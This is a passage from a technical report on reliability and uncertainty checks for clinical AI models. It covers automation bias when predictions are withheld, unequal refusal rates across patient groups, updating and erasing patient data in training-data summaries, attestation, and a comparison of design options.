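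Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided on treatment for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and arranged for about 89% of the withheld predictions to be wrong. The table covers only decisions where the prediction was doubtful.

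| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed that a deferral meant no opinion either way, but they may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions for which they saw predictions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups formally. The cases were also online, and those without AI always came first. The result is still a good reason to train staff before release and to word the alert so that it can't suggest a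 negative result, for example "No prediction for pneumonia: assess as usual".

Another option is to show the prediction with its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. However, more trust and faster review help patients only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify them.

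### Who is refused a prediction?

Refusals can fall mainly on particular groups, as they did on city residents in the RelAI test. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions are often least certain for under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain ones can widen differences in accuracy. Some people then get AI-supported decisions while others get unaided ones. If clinicians also miss more treatments when a prediction is withheld, the groups whose predictions are withheld most often will bear most of that harm.

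Good average figures can hide problems for some groups of patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that withholding predictions can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model looks well calibrated overall. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, using the same diagnostic threshold for all patients within each model. False-positive rates differed significantly by race in every model, with a median gap of 21 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. AUROC differed significantly by race in only 40 of the models. Some of the gap in false-positive rates may come from differences between hospitals, because the study combined patients from different hospitals.

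Using the same reliability threshold for all patient groups could cause similar differences. Before release, the developer should report what share of each group the check flags and how often the model is right about the flagged patients. The hospital can repeat this with its own past patients.

### After the model is retrained

A summary is valid for only one version of a model. The software should not run if the versions don't match, because it may produce plausible but meaningless scores. For example, if the University of California retrained COMPOSER's encoder, all the stored examples would be out of date, and the university would need the original records to encode them again.

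Summaries of the raw variables are easier to update. Suppose a developer has deleted the records of its first n₁ patients but kept their means μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁. After further training on n₂ new patients, it can calculate the combined summary exactly:

μ = (n₁μ₁ + n₂μ₂) / n

Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂) / n + (n₁n₂ / n²)(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ

where n = n₁ + n₂. A developer can't combine two autoencoders this way, but it can ship both and pass a patient whom either accepts. The developer has to rebuild a proxy, and if the old records are gone, it can do this only with newer patients.

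Even a correctly updated density summary can mislead after retraining. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new patients gets worse at conditions it used to handle well. The summary would still include earlier patients with those conditions, so the check would pass new patients with the same conditions even though the model's predictions for them are no longer reliable.

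Boussina and colleagues use a dashboard to compare the median of each input with limits taken from the training data, and they check the model's sensitivity and precision every two weeks. A plan written in advance sets the performance level at which they will retrain. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest the weekly or monthly refusal rate as another trigger, which a hospital can track without knowing patients' outcomes.

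### Erasing a patient from a summary already shipped

If a summary is truly anonymous, a patient's right to erasure doesn't apply to it. If it isn't, the developer has to remove that patient's contribution and send hospitals a new version. Deleting a prototype that is one patient's record is easy. The developer can subtract a patient's contribution exactly from means and covariances, provided it still has that patient's values. The dependable way to remove a patient from an autoencoder is to retrain it without them, which requires everyone else's records.

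Updating the file after a patient's data is erased can reveal information about that patient. Suppose the mean age of 193 patients is 40.000, and after one erasure the mean of the remaining 192 is 39.896. Anyone with both files can calculate 193 × 40.000 − 192 × 39.896 and learn that the person was 60. Removing several patients in one update makes it harder to work out one patient's data, and adding privacy noise can limit what the files reveal. An expiry date in each file would prevent a hospital from using an old version indefinitely.

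### Can a hospital verify the summary?

A digital signature on the model and the summary can prove that the developer released them together. The developer can also include invented patients and their correct scores, so the hospital can confirm that its software gives the same scores. This would catch mistakes such as variables in the wrong order, but neither measure proves that the developer calculated the summary from the model's training records.

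Property attestation could provide part of that proof. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) designed ways for a developer to prove a fact about its training data, such as the share of women, without revealing the data. In the more efficient method, the customer trains many models on data with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's parameters. This worked well for very high or low shares but badly near 50%. With false acceptances limited to 5%, it accepted only 53% of the valid models trained on hand X-rays and 13% of those trained on census data.

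The second method uses cryptography. The developer splits its data into two random-looking parts and sends them to separate servers, which jointly count the women and retrain the model without either seeing the records. This gives an exact answer, but it took 18 to 35 minutes and transferred 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, even for small networks. Retraining accounted for almost all of the time and data transfer. Duddu and colleagues suggest starting with the first method, which is less demanding, and using cryptography for disputed cases or spot checks.

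Both methods prove only a proportion, but a hospital needs proof that the summary matches the model. In principle, the two servers could also compute the means and covariances from the same data, which would add much less work than the retraining. Nobody appears to have tested this for a reliability check, and the developer would have to run this computation before deleting the records.

### How the designs compare

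The ratings below assume a model that uses a table of clinical measurements.

| Design | Speed | Local fit | Explanation | Upkeep | What must be retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | Good | Partial: finds close calls | Poor: only that the model is unsure | Fair: recalibrate after retraining | At most a few fitted numbers |
| Borders | Good | None | Good: identifies the variable | Fair: easy to widen, but erasing an extreme patient needs the records | Four numbers per variable, each possibly a patient's value |
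| Mean and covariance | Good | None | Good: identifies measurements that disagree | Good: the developer can add or subtract patients exactly | Means, covariances and the number of patients |
| Prototypes | Good | Fair, if each has the model's accuracy attached | Fair: shows the nearest typical patient | Fair: measure the accuracies again after retraining | Cluster centres, counts and accuracies |
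| Autoencoder with proxy | Good | Good in principle, but untested on patients | Fair for the autoencoder, poor for most proxies | Poor: a new proxy for each model version | Two small models and a threshold |
| Remote comparison | Good for a simple search, poor for DIsoN | Good for a search, none for DIsoN | Good for a search: can report results for similar patients | Good, but only while the records exist | All the training records, at the developer or data owner |
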